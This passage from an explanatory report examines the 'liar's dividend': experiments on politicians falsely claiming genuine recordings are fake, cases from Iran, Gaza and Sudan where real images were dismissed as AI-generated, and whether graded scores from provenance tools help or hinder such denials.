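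One experiment, with 2,996 people and only text reports, compared three responses from politicians, which were a claim of misinformation meant to create doubt, an apology, and a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology. It was only 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the existence of fakes lets politicians gain more support than they would from an ordinary false denial.

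Fact-checks may cancel the gain. In another of the experiments, some participants also read a statement rejecting the politician's claim. The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant, and the fact-check reduced the gain to almost nothing. This is encouraging, but the gain was small to begin with, and the correction came immediately. On a social network, it might come days later and reach fewer people.

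### The retest with video

These data were collected before the general public could make convincing AI videos. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, which presents the team's results to a general audience, suggests that false claims of deepfakes might work better as awareness of deepfakes grows.

Only one later experiment appears to have tested this. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, both of whom slurred their words. They told participants to imagine seeing the clip online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

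Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at an average of 4.4 and 4.1 on a 7-point scale after the false deepfake claim, compared with 3.0 for both after the apology. Those who read the claim were also more inclined to think that the video was manipulated. Even among those who read the apology, which acknowledged the incident, the average answer about whether one of the videos was manipulated was close to "undecided", so some doubt about genuine video existed without any denial.

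The experiment does not overturn the earlier result for video, because it had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms the misconduct, so the gap between lying and apologizing may reflect damage from the apology as well as any benefit from the lie. Most participants were students, and they were judging foreign politicians they could not vote for. There does not seem to be a retest with a silent group and data from 2025 or 2026, so the finding that people largely reject false claims that a video is fake rests on evidence at least four years old.

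Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that about a sixth of the effect, or 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points, came from people believing that the video was fake. The estimate is rough because it depends on a correlation between two ratings that participants gave at about the same time. But it agrees with the mixed evidence on belief from the American experiments, and it matters for provenance tools, which can only help by changing what people think about the recording.

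### Genuine material dismissed as fake

Cases from recent conflicts, several involving AI tools, show how people build false denials. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS described some of the clearest in an interview about Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, On the Media's *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*. On 28 December 2025, someone in a tall building in Tehran filmed a protester sitting down in front of armed security forces on motorcycles. The footage was blurry, and somebody enhanced a still from it with an AI editing tool, which merged two officers into one. The Israeli state's Persian-language account shared the edited picture. People then cited the flaws and the Israeli connection to dismiss the scene as an Israeli conspiracy, although the protest had happened.

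As Young and colleagues warned, a correct watermark detection can discredit a real event. In March 2026, a photograph circulated of a pilot in Kuwait who appeared to have only four fingers on each hand. AFP's *AI-enhanced images real events distort view Mideast war* (2026) reports that the agency's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in the photograph. They also found an earlier, blurry copy that verification tools classified as real, a video of the same scene, and satellite images that confirmed the location. Alimardani's *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026) describes how AI enhancement also damaged the cases of women in Iranian prisons by making real photographs of them look manufactured.

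A fake can also discredit a separate, genuine picture. After a widely shared image of bodies in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated, supporters of the Iranian government used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue (France 24, *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters*, 2026). France 24's journalists confirmed the real scene from videos shot at other angles. Alimardani suspects that some fakes are created to discredit genuine material. In one case, an account posing as an Iranian opposition group accused others of dubbing pro-monarchy chants onto protest footage, but she found that the same account had been the first to post the dubbed version.

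Others have invented forensic evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines photographs of the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were "very likely all AI-generated images". Two specialists who reviewed the heatmaps said they did not look like real forensic output, and one believed that AI had generated them. A second photographer had photographed the same scene from another position seconds later. The first photographer posted his original files beside the edited versions, but wrote that no proof would satisfy his accusers, and later deleted the post.

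Eight days after the strike, an account calling itself a research institute challenged the authenticity of a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique that looks for uneven compression, but ran it on a screenshot of an Instagram post. Screenshots add their own compression, so the test could not assess the original. The thread drew over 600,000 views. The newspaper explained the account's mistake, but anlen and Alimardani report that many in the Iranian diaspora already believed the image was AI-generated.

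People sometimes dismiss real images as AI-generated on suspicion alone. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph of freshly dug graves that Iran's foreign minister posted after a US strike hit a school in Minab. Some opposition accounts outside Iran called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. In Gaza, a displaced man raising money for food had to defend his existence because accounts on Bluesky mistook the garbled English embroidered on his blanket for an AI error.

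Professional organisations also act on suspicion. The German broadcaster DW reports that ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands, removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database in March 2026 because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. Agencies had received some fake pictures, so the caution was understandable, but removing the whole batch also removed any genuine photographs in it.

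### A denial that failed

People do not always believe a false claim that a recording is AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines reactions to two such claims in Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Later investigations disproved his claim. Of 105 well-liked comments on his post, 91% expressed distrust and only two accepted his explanation. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate the recording's inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, while others pointed to his reputation.

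Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army said that Hemedti, the commander of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him alive were fakes. Deepfake detection did not support the claim that the videos were fake. But when the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports questioned 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the news of his death, 47% disbelieved the video or were unsure about it.

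Mohamed attributes the difference largely to what people wanted to be true. Few wanted to excuse Ardol, whereas many hoped that Hemedti's death would end the war or thought it a just punishment. The technology had improved only slightly, if at all, between the two cases, so it can hardly explain the difference. Comments on an actual deepfake of the army's leader fit this account. Most people distrusted the post, but only 10% of their stated reasons concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who shared it.

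The comments came from people who chose to reply, and Mohamed used other users' likes to select which ones to analyse. They show how these people argued, but the general public may have been less sceptical of Ardol than his critics were.

### Why the cases give no rate

WITNESS started its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts. WITNESS says the Force has handled cases from countries including India, Mexico, Ghana, Sudan and Ukraine. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips during the pilot, and that the Force selected six high-impact ones for deeper investigation.

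Because of this selection, the casework is useful for studying how denials work but not for estimating how common they are. People send the Force a clip because somebody already doubts it, and the six cases, chosen for their impact, are not typical even of those clips. Estimating a rate would require the number of genuine recordings in circulation, the share falsely called fake, and the share of viewers who believed the accusation. Nobody has collected these figures. Denials that everyone ignored leave little trace, as do successful ones that no investigator examined.

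The accounts are also not fully independent. Alimardani wrote, co-wrote or supplied several of those above, and WITNESS campaigns for better provenance tools. The AFP, France 24 and DW reports come from separate newsrooms, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect one group's interests. But collecting more cases like these would not show how often false denials succeed.

The casework suggests that poor-quality recordings are the most exposed to the liar's dividend. WITNESS (2025) describes a video in which a person spoke clearly to the camera with no background noise, the conditions in which AI detectors are most accurate. Most disputed material is lower quality. Shaky, compressed footage of violence is therefore more likely than a studio interview to get an inconclusive score, even when it is genuine.

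### Would a graded result help the liar?

Suppose a tool reports that such footage is "62% likely genuine". The official whose troops appear in it can cite the remaining 38% as a reason for doubt. If the tool is calibrated, that much doubt is reasonable given only the tool's evidence, but citing it becomes misleading once there is more evidence. If footage from a second camera turns up, and it is 50 times as likely to exist if the event is real as if it is not, the probability that the recording is genuine rises from 62% to about 99%. The official can still quote the old score.

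The experiments support one part of this worry, since vague doubt raised support for politicians after text reports. It is conjecture that a number from a respected tool would add to that doubt, and none of the cases above involves someone quoting a real intermediate score. The accuser in the Niloofar Square case used heatmaps that were apparently invented. Hiding the scores of real tools would not have prevented that accusation, because someone willing to invent a strong result has little need for a weak score from a real tool. However, experts would find a genuine score harder to dismiss as nonsense.

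Binary verdicts carry a different risk, that a public mistake discredits the tool. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings and checks 300 prominent ones, it has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong. Anyone who wants to dismiss its later results can then cite the mistake. If the tool had reported "62%" instead, its developers could reply that they expected such results to be wrong in 38 cases out of 100. This might plausibly protect the tool's reputation, but no study of provenance tools has tested it. The nearest evidence, from the road-salting game, is discouraging, because less accurate forecasts reduced trust about as much when they came with a probability as when they did not.

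We can calculate the effect on how much doubt a liar can raise among people who reason correctly. The table does this for the two-grade watermark detector, using the assumptions of the supermarket example, including a 10% rate of fabrication. It shows the chance of fabrication that a liar could truthfully cite, averaged over all genuine recordings.

| What the public sees | Average chance of fabrication |
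|---|---|
| No check | 10% |
| Verdict that counts only strong hits | 3.3% |
| Verdict that counts every hit | 2.0% |
| Both grades | 1.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from checking at all, and showing the grades is only slightly better than giving the more lenient verdict. On average, graded reporting leaves less room for doubt about genuine recordings, but it gives liars a strong argument against a few of them, and liars will naturally focus on those few. Of 10,000 genuine recordings, 90 will get a weak hit by mistake. For each of these, as in the supermarket case, a liar can cite a 71% chance of fabrication under the graded report but only 3% under the strict verdict.

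This calculation applies only to reasonable doubt. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of a lying politician's advantage over an apologetic one comes from people believing that the video is fake. If so, even a perfect provenance display could remove only a small part of that advantage. Some people also apply a standard that no result can meet, so they can reject 99% as easily as 62%. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes people who demanded impossible proof of every killing while accepting official denials without scrutiny.

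A credible graded answer to a false denial might reduce doubt. The fact-check experiment offers some support, because correcting the politician's claim removed the small gain. But the correction rejected the claim and did not give a probability, so an answer such as "99% likely to be genuine, because two photographers recorded the scene" remains untested. The experiments on official statistics suggest that admitting uncertainty precisely need not reduce trust in an organisation much. The Sudanese evidence suggests that the organisation's standing may matter more than its wording, since Mohamed reports that people there accuse fact-checkers of bias when a finding contradicts their politics.

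An organisation could at least publish a graded answer sooner than a definite one. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a lie can work even if it is later disproved, because it only needs to create "an interval of doubt" before the truth comes out. An organisation that waits until it is certain leaves that interval open, but it could instead publish early, state its confidence and revise later. Experts already do this in some cases. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that experts judged a clip of Evin prison in Tehran during the June 2025 war "likely" to be AI-generated, and that the Rapid Response Force supported that finding. Nobody appears to have measured how the public understood "likely", or whether people would have seen a later revision as honest updating or as a retreat.
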